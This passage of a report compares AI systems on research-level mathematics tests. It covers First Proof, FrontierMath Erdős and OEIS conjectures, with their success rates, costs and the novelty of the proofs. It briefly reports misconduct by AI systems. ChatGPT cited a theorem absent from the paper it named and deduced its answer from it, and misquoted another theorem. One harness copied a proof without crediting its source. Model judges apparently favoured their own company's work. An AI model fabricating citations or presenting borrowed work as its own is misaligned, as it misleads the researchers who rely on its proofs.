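For the test in June, ten mathematicians or small teams each supplied a problem they had solved, with a proof of at most eight pages. They also stated in advance how new the argument was and how long it had taken. The organisers screened the problems with several public models, each with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the final ten. They discarded two other candidates at this stage because their answers followed quickly from published work.

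Only publicly available models could take part, either alone or in a harness. This excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). The four entrants were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without a harness and three academic harnesses: ProofCouncil, mainly from ETH Zurich; the Moonshot Harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA); and Princeton's Momus. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

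The systems produced 39 solutions, one fewer than expected, because repeated errors from OpenAI's servers kept ProofCouncil from answering problem 6. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three specialists. These referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Revisions counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to make them without checking the result. Solutions that needed at most minor revisions passed.

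The referees passed 17 of the 39 solutions, judged that 3 needed major revisions and rejected 19. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT on five each, and Momus on one.

Neither the authors nor the AI system had a complete answer to Problem 3, one of the seven problems on which at least one system passed. The problem concerns weights that add up to 1, each of which is kept with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the chance of keeping a total weight of at least p is always at least p. The authors could prove this inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by linking it to a conjecture that is almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil did not find this link but proved the inequality when p is 1/k for any positive whole number k, and also when p is 2/k for k of 6 or more, which seems to be new.

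### A copied proof, a new proof and a failure

The June referees judged some correct proofs to be more original than others. Problem 2 is a variation on the question of how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, if you twist it and glue its ends together to make a Möbius band. Richard Schwartz of Brown University proved that the strip must be longer than √3 times its width, or about 17.3 centimetres for a strip 10 centimetres wide. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with triangles that may change shape in a limited way, and asked for a proof that the limit is still √3.

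Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years. The original question had been open for almost 50 years, and he had worked on it on and off for about four years. He wrote in advance that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own.

All three successful systems adapted Schwartz's published argument, so none of them gave reason to be that impressed. The UCLA harness cited two older papers on Möbius bands but left out Schwartz's, which one referee called "pretty shocking". ChatGPT cited his paper only as background for the second half of the proof, although the first half followed it closely. ProofCouncil added its own construction from six triangles, which surprised the referees. Abouzaid and colleagues think a journal would probably have rejected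 a human author at once for ProofCouncil's missing attribution. But under their grading rules, bad citations couldn't lower a correct proof's grade below "minor revisions".

Problem 5 gave a very different result. It concerns an elastic string with both ends fixed at height zero. Random kicks hit the string everywhere, and any point that passes through height zero also gets an infinitely sharp push. The question is whether the string can have more than one long-run statistical pattern of movement. The push is too irregular for the usual methods. The three authors needed four to five weeks to solve the problem. They say they also needed the right mix of people, since some had the main idea for the proof and others knew how to establish the estimates it required.

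ProofCouncil proved that there is at most one such pattern, and all three referees rated its solution essentially flawless. It used one of the main tools from the human proof in a different way and established a stronger intermediate result. The computing cost $313. ChatGPT also claimed a complete proof, but it misquoted a theorem about a property that holds almost everywhere, using it as if the property held everywhere. Proving that it holds everywhere was the whole difficulty. The referees thought a non-expert would struggle to find this mistake.

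No system made substantial progress on problem 4, from Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It concerns ways of mapping one four-dimensional box onto another without increasing the area of any surface inside it, and the task is to find limits on the size of the second box. ProofCouncil got the furthest. It spent $951, more than on any other problem, found some of the ideas in Guth's solution and reported that its proof was incomplete. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem. ChatGPT cited a theorem that does not appear in the Guth paper it named. The theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, and ChatGPT deduced its answer from it.

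In September a later harness, Ansatz, solved problem 4, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. It had no web access, but it needed more time than its operators had originally allowed. Only AI models judged the proof, and the same study gives reason for caution about such verdicts. In another version of the harness, AI agents reviewing their own work rejected 3 of 831 submissions. A fresh model rechecked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20.

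### Human time and machine cost

Guth had spent about two weeks on his problem, at roughly a third of his working time. That is much less than the human effort behind some of the problems the systems solved:

| Second-batch problem | Authors' estimate of human time | Systems that passed | Cost of ChatGPT's attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, topology | Three or four hours | 4 of 4 | $13 |
| 1, computability | Several days | 3 of 4 | $13 |
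| 4, geometry | Two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 | $10 |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 | $8 |
| 5, random equations | Four or five weeks | 1 of 4 | $11 |
| 6, lattices | Four or five months for two people | 2 of 3 | $11 |

So how long people took to solve a problem was a poor guide to how hard it was for the systems. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thinks that the problems the systems didn't solve tended to be further from published work, in their subject or in the ideas they needed. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team told Castelvecchi that on some problems the systems lacked one unexpected idea, while on others they had the right approach but couldn't complete the details.

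The human times also include work that the systems didn't have to do. The months in the last row cover two attempts on a larger conjecture, during which Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy realised that they could prove a stronger result. ChatGPT was given a finished statement to prove, so its $11 solution, while still impressive, didn't replace five months of research.

The harnesses cost far more to run than ChatGPT. The full run cost $117 for ChatGPT, $3,186 for ProofCouncil and $4,799 for the UCLA harness. Both harnesses relied mainly on the same OpenAI model. ProofCouncil solved two problems that ChatGPT didn't, but failed problem 6 because of the server errors. The UCLA harness solved the same five problems as ChatGPT at 41 times the cost.

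### The third batch: penalties for wrong answers

The organisers allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages in the third batch and ran five systems between 2 and 5 October. Thirty reviewers then met at Carnegie Mellon University to score correctness, exposition and attribution separately, each from −1 to 1. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5 for correctness. A missing answer scored zero and a wrong one could score less, so a system could now do better by declining a problem than by answering it wrongly.

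First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models that each system used:

| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| OpenAI, no harness | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Anthropic's Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. The comparison for ProofCouncil presumably counts problem 6 as solved in June, since its official score then was six. Both also became cheaper. ProofCouncil's whole run cost $1,888, or about $210 per correct solution, and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36, or about $5. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra, at an extra cost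 of about $926 each.

MerLean, a harness that uses GPT-6 Astra, scored three points lower than the model did alone. Repeatedly checking and rewriting work can evidently make it worse, or direct effort to the wrong places.

Siege declined five of the ten problems, as the new scoring encouraged. Only three of the five answers it submitted were correct, so it wasn't very good at detecting its own mistakes. GPT-6 Astra submitted answers to all ten, and a larger share of them were correct.

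Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. It submitted solutions at a total cost of about $2,000, and reviewers found major errors in all of them. They generally considered it less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025. The organisers concluded that open-weight models lag much further behind in research mathematics than on general tests, where Epoch AI had measured a gap of about four months in May. One harness running one model is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The organisers plan to test open-weight systems separately in the next batch, in January 2027, to find out how they fail.

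The writing had improved less than the mathematics. In June, referees often complained that the systems explained routine steps in detail and then dismissed the hardest one as a "standard argument". They also noted that solutions to the geometric problems lacked the diagrams a human author would have drawn. In October, a third of ProofCouncil's answers still had a negative average score for exposition. ProofCouncil cost $1,852 more than GPT-6 Astra, and its citations were better: reviewers judged them adequate in seven of its ten solutions, but in only four of Astra's.

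### What nine out of ten means

Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a system has a 70% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its chance of solving nine or ten in one batch is 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 15%. ProofCouncil could therefore have solved nine by luck, even if its long-run success rate is only the 70% that GPT-6 Astra scored. Luck is a less likely explanation because ProofCouncil also led in June, when it did at least as well as ChatGPT on every problem that both attempted. Each system also had only one run, and the two versions of Aletheia showed how much changing the base model can alter the results. The rise from June to October is even harder to interpret because both the problems and the models changed.

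There is also no human score to compare with nine out of ten, because no mathematician attempted the whole batch in 24 hours. Each author worked on a problem from their own field, with no time limit, and submitted it because they had solved it, so the humans' ten out of ten only reflects how the problems were chosen. Even so, the headline of Castelvecchi's article on the June results was that humans outperform AI, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* graded the systems like a student.

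A whole mathematics department might be a fairer comparison than one person. OpenAI suggested in February that a department with expertise in the right areas could conceivably solve many of the first ten questions in a week. Nobody has tested this, but it would be worth doing. Giving a team of specialists the same problems, the same internet access and a fixed deadline would distinguish problems that are hard for everyone from those that are hard only for AI systems.

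The best evidence of expertise in these tests is the range of fields in which a system can prove results. In October one system produced correct proofs in fields from geometry and topology to statistics, a wider range than any individual mathematician has. Each proof cost about as much as a few hours of a specialist's time. When a researcher needs a lemma from an unfamiliar field, such a system can already do much of what an expert colleague would, if the lemma has a reasonably short proof.

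The colleague would usually also have to isolate the right statement, make it precise and establish that it was within reach. In these tests, someone had already done that. Schwartz's problem even included the answer, √3, and asked only for a proof. Other problems were phrased as yes-or-no questions, and the weaker systems sometimes spent their whole effort on the wrong answer, as Momus did on problems 1 and 8 in June. A researcher faces that risk all the time, and can also spend months on a true statement that nobody has the tools to prove.

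The researcher would also need to know which of the ten proofs was wrong. If ProofCouncil's one failure looked like its nine successes, a user without the organisers' referees would have to check all ten. Checking them would be less of a burden than in February, when public models gave ten confident answers and eight were wrong, but it would still take someone who knows the field. A system that submitted nothing for the problem it couldn't solve would be much more useful than one that submitted a wrong proof, even though both would have nine correct answers.

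Now that the systems have between them solved every problem in a batch, the organisers will need harder problems to distinguish the best systems. They can allow longer proofs, as they did in October, but they can't include a problem that its author failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom removed that limit by using open conjectures.

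## Tests on open problems chosen in advance

If testers fix a list of unsolved problems and a budget before any model starts, the failures are on record as well as the successes, so anyone can calculate the success rate and the cost per solution. Researchers published several such tests between May and October 2026, with success rates from about 3% to more than 50%.

### Sixty-eight difficult conjectures

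FrontierMath Erdős is the hardest of these tests. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures, which make up about a tenth of the Erdős problems open in August 2026. He included only problems whose solution, if found by a person, would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom admit that the choice is very personal. For example, seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom roughly estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

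Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. The models had no internet connection, but they could use Lean, Python, a computer algebra system and 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none.

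Including the 66 failures, which cost $300 each, Astra's run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. This estimate is imprecise because there were only two successes, which are consistent with a true success rate from about 0.4% to 10% and therefore a cost per solution between roughly $3,000 and $80,000.

The real run cost more than this because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices. The software calculated Astra's costs using Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's, so each failed attempt actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices. This excluded a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405.

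They also made less systematic attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Including the original run, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
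| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems. Astra also attempted 56 of the remaining conjectures two to five times each, 172 attempts in all, and solved none, but it solved problems 74 and 126 every time it tried them. Its success therefore depended much more on the conjecture than on luck, which makes the gap between Astra and the other four models more convincing than a score of two to zero suggests.

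Epoch AI concluded that AI breakthroughs on problems like these were "real but still fairly uncommon", at least for a model that has to write its proof in Lean for $300. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter of the list, in about two months, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page. OpenAI's October release accounted for many of these solutions. This result isn't comparable with Astra's 3%, because nobody fixed the budget or the number of attempts for the 17 solutions.

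### Problem 1: sets with distinct subset sums

Erdős called problem 1 "perhaps my first serious problem". It dates from 1931, when he was 18, and was probably the oldest of his problems still open.

Erdős wanted to know how small the largest number, N, can be in a set of n positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The set {1, 2, 4} qualifies because its eight subsets have the sums 0 (for the empty subset) through 7. The set {1, 2, 3} doesn't, because 1 + 2 = 3.

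Powers of 2 always work, and for n = 4 they give {1, 2, 4, 8}, with N = 8. But {3, 5, 6, 7} is better, because its largest number is 7. Its 16 subset sums are 0, 3, 18, 21 and every whole number from 5 to 16.

The ratio N/2ⁿ compares N with the number of subsets. It is always 1/2 for powers of 2, and it is 7/16 for {3, 5, 6, 7}. Doubling every number in a set and then including 1 makes the set larger but keeps the ratio the same. For example, {3, 5, 6, 7} becomes {1, 6, 10, 12, 14}, whose ratio is 14/32, or 7/16. The sums are still all different because those that include the 1 are odd and the others are even. So once someone finds a set with a low ratio, larger sets can have it too, and the only question is how low the ratio can go. The record before Astra, set by Tom Bohman in 1998, was about 0.22. Erdős conjectured that the ratio always stays above some positive constant.

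A simple argument gives a weaker limit. The 2ⁿ sums are different whole numbers between 0 and nN, so nN + 1 must be at least 2ⁿ, and the ratio can't be much less than 1/n. Most of the sums lie fairly close to their average, so they must fit into a narrower range. Erdős and Leo Moser used this in the 1950s to raise the limit to a constant times 1/√n. But both limits shrink towards zero as n grows, so neither proves the conjecture.

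GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the ratio can be made as small as you like. The proof uses linear algebra to construct larger and larger square tables of fractions whose determinants approach zero. These tables have special properties that allow them to be turned into sets with distinct subset sums. The proof doesn't show how large n must be to reach a particular ratio, such as 0.1, although Bloom thinks a little more work would probably provide this. He found the argument more natural in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and has published a sketch of that version. Mathematicians still don't know how quickly the ratio can fall, only that it can't fall faster than a constant times 1/√n.

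### The other four solutions

The proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, is surprisingly short. A tree is a connected network without loops, and the conjecture is that any network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points. When k is 4, this limit equals n. It can't be lower, because a collection of separate triangles has exactly as many links as points, and a tree with four points doesn't fit inside a triangle.

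Astra's proof counts the same set of cases in two ways. Each case is an ordering of the n points in which one later point, linked to the first, is marked. If the network has m links, there are 2m(n − 1)! cases. For a tree with k points, a case is a failure if the points up to the marked one contain no copy of the tree that starts at the first point. Astra proved by induction that there are at most (k − 2)n! failures. If the network contains no copy of the tree, every case is a failure, so 2m(n − 1)! is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! shows that m is at most (k − 2)n/2. A network with more links must therefore contain the tree.

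Problem 126 concerns how many primes divide at least one sum of two different numbers from a set. For {1, 2, 3}, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. In 1934, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that a set of n numbers always gives at least a constant times log n such primes. Erdős later asked for a lower bound that grows faster than log n, and Astra proved one that grows like √n. When n is a million, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000. Astra's four successful attempts contained three different proofs, which gave lower bounds that grow like n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and √n.

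Problem 74 is about colouring the points of an infinite network so that linked points have different colours. Suppose that any n of the points need only two colours after you delete a few links, and the number of deletions allowed grows extremely slowly with n. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole network might still need infinitely many colours, however slow this growth was. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if the growth is slow enough.

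Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five. The problem concerns the maximum number of links a network of n points can have without containing a given pattern. Astra proved that for every fraction α that is at least 1 and less than 2, there is a two-colourable pattern for which this maximum grows like n^α. Mathematicians had already proved many special cases, and Bloom says it will take some time to work out how Astra's proof relates to that earlier work.

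### Conjectures about integer sequences

Less famous conjectures are much easier for AI systems. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) catalogues lists of whole numbers, such as the primes, and its contributors often add conjectures about them. In one sequence, the n-th term is the sum of the remainders when 1², 2², …, n² are divided by n. For n = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10. Aspen Meissner conjectured in 2025 that the n-th term is never more than (n² − 1)/2, which is 12 for n = 5. A model proved the conjecture at a cost of $86.

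Researchers at Google DeepMind began with 2,649 open conjectures from the encyclopedia and used their Gemini model to choose 500 that were interesting, not famous and suitable for automated proof. A Gemini-based agent translated these into Lean, and the researchers dropped eight for technical reasons. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that their system, AlphaProof Nexus, solved 44 of the remaining 492, or 9%.

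AlphaProof Nexus is an elaborate harness that keeps a collection of unfinished Lean proofs. Gemini agents repeatedly pick one and try to improve it. Other agents rank the drafts by plausibility, clarity and novelty to decide which deserve more work. The agents can also pass a gap in a proof to AlphaProof, a program that searches for formal proofs.

Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave the same conjectures to ordinary language models with three simple tools: a command line, a text editor and a display of the remaining budget. He ran some models on all 492 conjectures with a limit of $50 each, and newer models on a random 100 with a limit of $200:

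| Model | Conjectures | Limit for each | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | $50 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 492 | $50 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 492 | $50 | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | $200 | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | $200 | 43% |

Opus's successful attempts cost $10 on average. If each of its 345 failures used the full $50, all the attempts together cost about $18,700, or roughly $130 for each of the 147 solutions.

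Adamczewski also tried giving the models the 476,000 papers that the Erdős test later used, and tried a more complex agent that could delegate work to copies of itself and keep notes. Neither improved the success rate. Each tenfold increase in spending raised it by only about ten percentage points. Opus solved more than three times as many conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus at a similar average cost per success. This suggests that AlphaProof Nexus's elaborate search may not have been worthwhile, but Opus was also released about three months after the Gemini model inside AlphaProof Nexus, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the harness.

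Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. Some of the Lean statements are also likely to misstate the conjectures. In 2016 Neil Sloane conjectured that one sequence was a shifted copy of another from a figure in someone else's paper. The Lean version defined the second sequence as the first one, so a model proved the statement immediately, for $3. People had reviewed the 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus solved and found no such errors, but Adamczewski didn't check the rest.

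AlphaProof Nexus did much worse on Erdős's problems, solving nine of the 353 formal statements, or 2.5%. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* puts the computing cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for every statement attempted, each success cost about $12,000. The system worked on its own for hours or days, but Aarhus University says one of its mathematicians, Gergely Bérczi, helped identify suitable problems and validate the solutions.

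A fixed list gives a meaningful success rate only if the problems on it are really open. Jiang and colleagues point out that nobody had checked whether each of the 700 Erdős problems in Google DeepMind's earlier run was open.

### A random sample from new papers

To avoid choosing problems by hand, Jenne and colleagues collected conjectures from recent papers, used two models to remove those that weren't really open, and picked 200 papers at random, with one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 first. Sol Pro then tried the unsolved ones using Sol's notes, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those still unsolved using both sets of notes.

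The three rounds produced 70 proposed counterexamples and 55 proposed proofs. A fresh copy of the model that wrote each solution then reviewed it, and 105 (84%) passed, equal to just over half the sample. Based on median costs, the three rounds cost about $400, or about $4 per passing solution. The true average is probably higher, because a few long attempts can cost far more than the median.

The reviewing models classed about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two rounds as objects that a specialist would try first, and the rest as standard constructions. The first group includes a ring of five points, which is the smallest network that needs three colours despite having no triangles, and five points that are all linked to each other, which form the smallest network you can't draw on paper without crossing lines. The models classed five of the six counterexamples from the third round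 as requiring a choice that wasn't obvious.

Many of the counterexamples from the first two rounds also relied on loose wording in the conjectures. One was the trivial group, which has a single element. Some solutions included a section explaining that they refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated" and how to amend the statement to rule out the counterexample. Such an answer helps the conjecture's author correct it, but it doesn't settle the question the author had in mind.

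Nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that later papers had already settled, and the models could find those papers because they had web access in the first round. Three of the nine still gave an independent argument. Other proofs followed almost immediately from published results. Jenne and colleagues warn readers not to treat their figures as rates of newly solved open problems, because no expert checked the solutions.

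*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also relied on models to check solutions, but had four models judge each one separately. It tested seven models on 82 open problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, with up to 12 hours per problem and no web access. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average success rate of 14%.

### Why the success rates differ

| Test | Problems | How researchers chose them | Who or what checked | Highest success rate | Rough cost per success |
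|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus on Erdős statements | 353 | All those already in Lean | Lean | 2.5% | $12,000, if every attempt cost $300 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | An expert picked the hardest and most interesting | Lean | 3% | $10,000 |
| OpenProblemBench | 82 | From the research literature, favouring checkable solutions | Four models | 14% | Not known |
| OEIS Open, all conjectures | 492 | A model picked ones that weren't famous | Lean | 30% | $130 |
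| OpenConjecture (Jenne and colleagues) | 200 | At random from recent papers | One model | 52% | $4 |

Most of the gap between the results of the two Epoch AI tests comes from the problems themselves. Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of the OEIS conjectures it attempted and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43%, but neither solved any of the Erdős conjectures. The Lean requirement and the budget can't explain the drop, because both tests required Lean proofs and the Erdős test allowed $300 per problem, compared with $200 for the OEIS conjectures.

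Astra's results vary even more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the original FrontierMath test. The questions on that test already have known answers, so they are a different kind of task from problems that specialists have failed to solve for decades.

The budget has a smaller effect. On the OEIS conjectures, raising the limit from $50 to $300 would add only about eight percentage points to the success rate if the trend continued. With extra money, Astra solved three more of the Erdős problems, but most of the list remained unsolved after repeated attempts.

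The standard of checking matters more. In the OpenProblemBench study, two judges each counted 9 of Astra's 82 solutions as correct, a third counted 13 and a fourth counted 15. The fourth was GPT-5.6 Sol, which, like Astra, comes from OpenAI. Sol gave both OpenAI models higher scores than any other judge did, and all five models from other companies their lowest scores. It may have recognised good proofs that the other judges missed, or it may have favoured arguments written in a familiar style. Either way, this is a reason to be careful with Jenne and colleagues' results, because each of their models reviewed solutions by another copy of itself.

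But lenient checking can't explain the whole difference. If experts rejected half of the 105 solutions that passed review, Jenne and colleagues' success rate would still be about 26%, far above the 3% on the Erdős conjectures. A better explanation is that authors often publish conjectures they haven't tried hard to prove. Some expect a proof is within reach, and others miss a simple counterexample.

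A mathematician deciding whether to pay for an attempt should therefore consider how much effort people have already put into the problem. OpenConjecture is the best guide for a conjecture posed last month, and an attempt costing a few dollars may well produce something worth reading. For a famous problem with decades of papers on it, the Erdős test is a much closer comparison, and the mathematician should expect to pay for many failures.

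### Does the Lean requirement understate ability?

A model in the Erdős test has to formalize its solution as well as find it. Epoch AI illustrates the difficulty with the unit distance disproof, which took 18 pages on paper but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Mathlib lacked a deep theorem that the written version could cite. The formalization took three weeks. A model that found the same disproof during the Erdős test would have had only 72 hours, so it would almost certainly have scored zero despite finding one of the best results of the year.

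This penalty most affects proofs that use a lot of advanced theory. At least three of Astra's five solutions are short or elementary, as you would expect if the test filters out long, advanced proofs. The choice of problems reduces this bias somewhat, because many of Erdős's problems are about networks and whole numbers and may have elementary solutions. The test also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, although mathematicians would often accept that as a final answer.

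But formalization is getting easier. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a harness that formalized all seven main theorems it attempted from two papers on Erdős problems. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 49 of 56 research-level formalization tasks, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026). One task was to formalize a 2006 theorem whose published proof is only six pages long but depends on three results that weren't available in Lean. The model found another proof that avoided them.

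These tasks all start from a theorem that someone has already proved, so they don't show how often a model finds a new proof and then fails to formalize it. Astra's higher score without Lean, 14% on OpenProblemBench compared with 3% on the Erdős conjectures, doesn't show this either, because the problems were different and models did the judging. Experts could find out directly by reading the records of Astra's 66 failed attempts and counting the correct proofs that it never wrote in Lean.

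## Whether the results are new and whether people understand them

A success rate gives a routine solution the same weight as a brilliant one. To compare AI systems with expert mathematicians, we also need to know how original the systems' proofs are and what people can learn from them.

### Four degrees of novelty

The least original solutions are copied, meaning that someone has already published them. The Erdős solutions that OpenAI announced in October 2025 are an example. Gowers (2026) recalls in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that such cases made it possible at first to laugh off the claims about AI. A transferred proof adapts a known argument to a new setting, as three systems did in First Proof with Schwartz's work on Möbius bands. A recombined proof uses known methods that nobody had put together for that problem. The most original proofs depend on a new idea that a specialist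 couldn't assemble from existing work.

In May 2026, Castelvecchi wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that the systems were still mostly rehashing techniques from the literature. By August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) classed most AI results as counterexamples or novel applications of known techniques, a higher level of novelty than Castelvecchi described.

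Experts find it hard to place a particular proof on this scale, partly because nobody has read everything. A step that looks like deep thought may come from an obscure paper the model has absorbed. In the Yang–Mills case, it took a committee of specialists to notice that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the work its construction relied on.

Hindsight also makes proofs look easier. Gowers says experts are often amazed at first, then decide that a suitable person could have found the argument with one small hint. But many human proofs also look easy once someone has explained them. How original a proof seems also depends on how much detail you consider. In broad terms, the unit distance disproof is Erdős's grid in a different number system. A more detailed description includes letting the degree of that system grow without limit, which one expert had considered and found too daunting.

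Much good human work recombines known methods. The history of the Komlós conjecture, a problem about splitting things evenly, has several examples. Joel Spencer's 1985 bound used one of József Beck's techniques, and Wojciech Banaszczyk's better 1998 bound built on a theorem Apostolos Giannopoulos had proved the year before. In 2010 Nikhil Bansal turned Beck's technique into an efficient algorithm by adding a standard optimisation method. These were all major advances, so an AI proof that recombines known methods can still be expert work.

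### What kinds of problem suit language models

A few days after OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, tried to explain why almost all of the most famous AI results so far had been counterexamples. He doubts that models have a special talent for finding them. Finding a counterexample means proving that something exists, but so does much of mathematics. Vinogradov's theorem, for instance, is that there exists a number beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes, and nobody would call that an example. Even in an ordinary proof, mathematicians keep looking for things that may exist, such as a lemma that would complete the argument.

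Gowers starts instead from two advantages that models clearly have: they know a lot of mathematics, and they work fast enough to try many approaches that fail. When looking for examples, a model should be good at trying standard ones, picking a random or typical object, and building an object piece by piece to meet a list of easy conditions. It should have less of an advantage with methods that require judging whether an approach is making progress, such as leaving most of an object unspecified and letting the attempted proof show what it has to be, or repeatedly repairing a failed guess.

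Gowers calls this judgement a "nose". Suppose a proof takes 15 steps, with ten plausible choices at each step. An exhaustive search would have to cover 10¹⁵ routes, but someone who can discard all but two choices each time has only 32,768 left. A five-step proof has just 100,000 routes, and a fast machine can search them all without this judgement. So Gowers expects people to keep their advantage longest on problems that need long chains of good choices.

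His evidence is partly personal. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often reported that it had reduced the question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but after five such reductions he saw no obvious progress. Jenne and colleagues saw something similar in their 200 conjectures. Failed attempts typically contained five to eight proved statements and seemed almost finished, but those with more proved statements were no more likely to lead to a solution in the next round. Some of the progress was real, though, since seven of the eleven proofs in the last round built on earlier attempts.

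Gowers expected his analysis to become outdated quickly, and part of it has. Since August, AI systems have proved the local smoothing conjecture, the Unique Games conjecture and, with Levent Alpöge, the Riemann hypothesis, none of which is a counterexample. His explanation has held up better than the pattern he set out to explain. Alpöge says he chose the direction of the Riemann proof and Claude supplied much of the technique, which roughly fits Gowers's analysis. But Claude also proposed the length of the central chain, so the work wasn't cleanly divided.

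Gowers also says that a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him that models had cleared this hurdle. The problem is to find how many points a set can have in a certain kind of grid if no three are in a line. The 2016 proof greatly improved on the earlier bounds, used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and led to a flurry of further work.

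### Programs that judge novelty

If AI systems produce thousands of proofs, experts can't trace the earlier work behind each one, so researchers have tried to automate this. Jenne and colleagues asked models to rate counterexamples on a four-step scale from "off-the-shelf" to "genuinely novel", and at most one got the top rating. They also counted how often solutions introduced their own definitions, a rough sign of new concepts, and found that 340 of 410 responses introduced none. However, as in the study's correctness checks, each model was judging the work of a copy of itself.

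*Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a program that translates a theorem into Lean and searches for it in Mathlib and in two indexes that together contain about 17 million statements. The program then tests whether Lean's automatic tactics can prove the theorem in seconds. A third test compares two proofs by the results they cite. If the proofs cite ten different results in total and six appear in both, the distance between the proofs is 0.4.

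Porto tested the program on papers their authors had withdrawn for duplicating earlier work, and found problems that a better program would also face. A Lean translation can compile without matching the original theorem. The duplicated results were often too old to be in the indexes, so no search could find them. The preprint server also deletes the source files of withdrawn papers, so other researchers can't easily repeat the test. Porto didn't use the comparison of proofs in these experiments.

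Even a perfect literature search could establish only that nobody had proved the Komlós conjecture before, not whether the proof contained a new idea or recombined known ones.

*ProofDiff* (Tsafrir, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) compares the arguments themselves. The program maps each proof's claims and how they depend on each other, then suggests which parts of the two proofs correspond. When one AI model had reworded another's proof that there are infinitely many primes, the program matched the lemmas, the theorems and their proofs. When two proofs of a standard inequality used different methods, its high-confidence matches covered only the shared definition and the theorem. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested only four pairs of elementary proofs and judged the matches themselves. They intend the program to support human reviewers and state that a missing match isn't evidence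 of novelty.

### The Komlós conjecture

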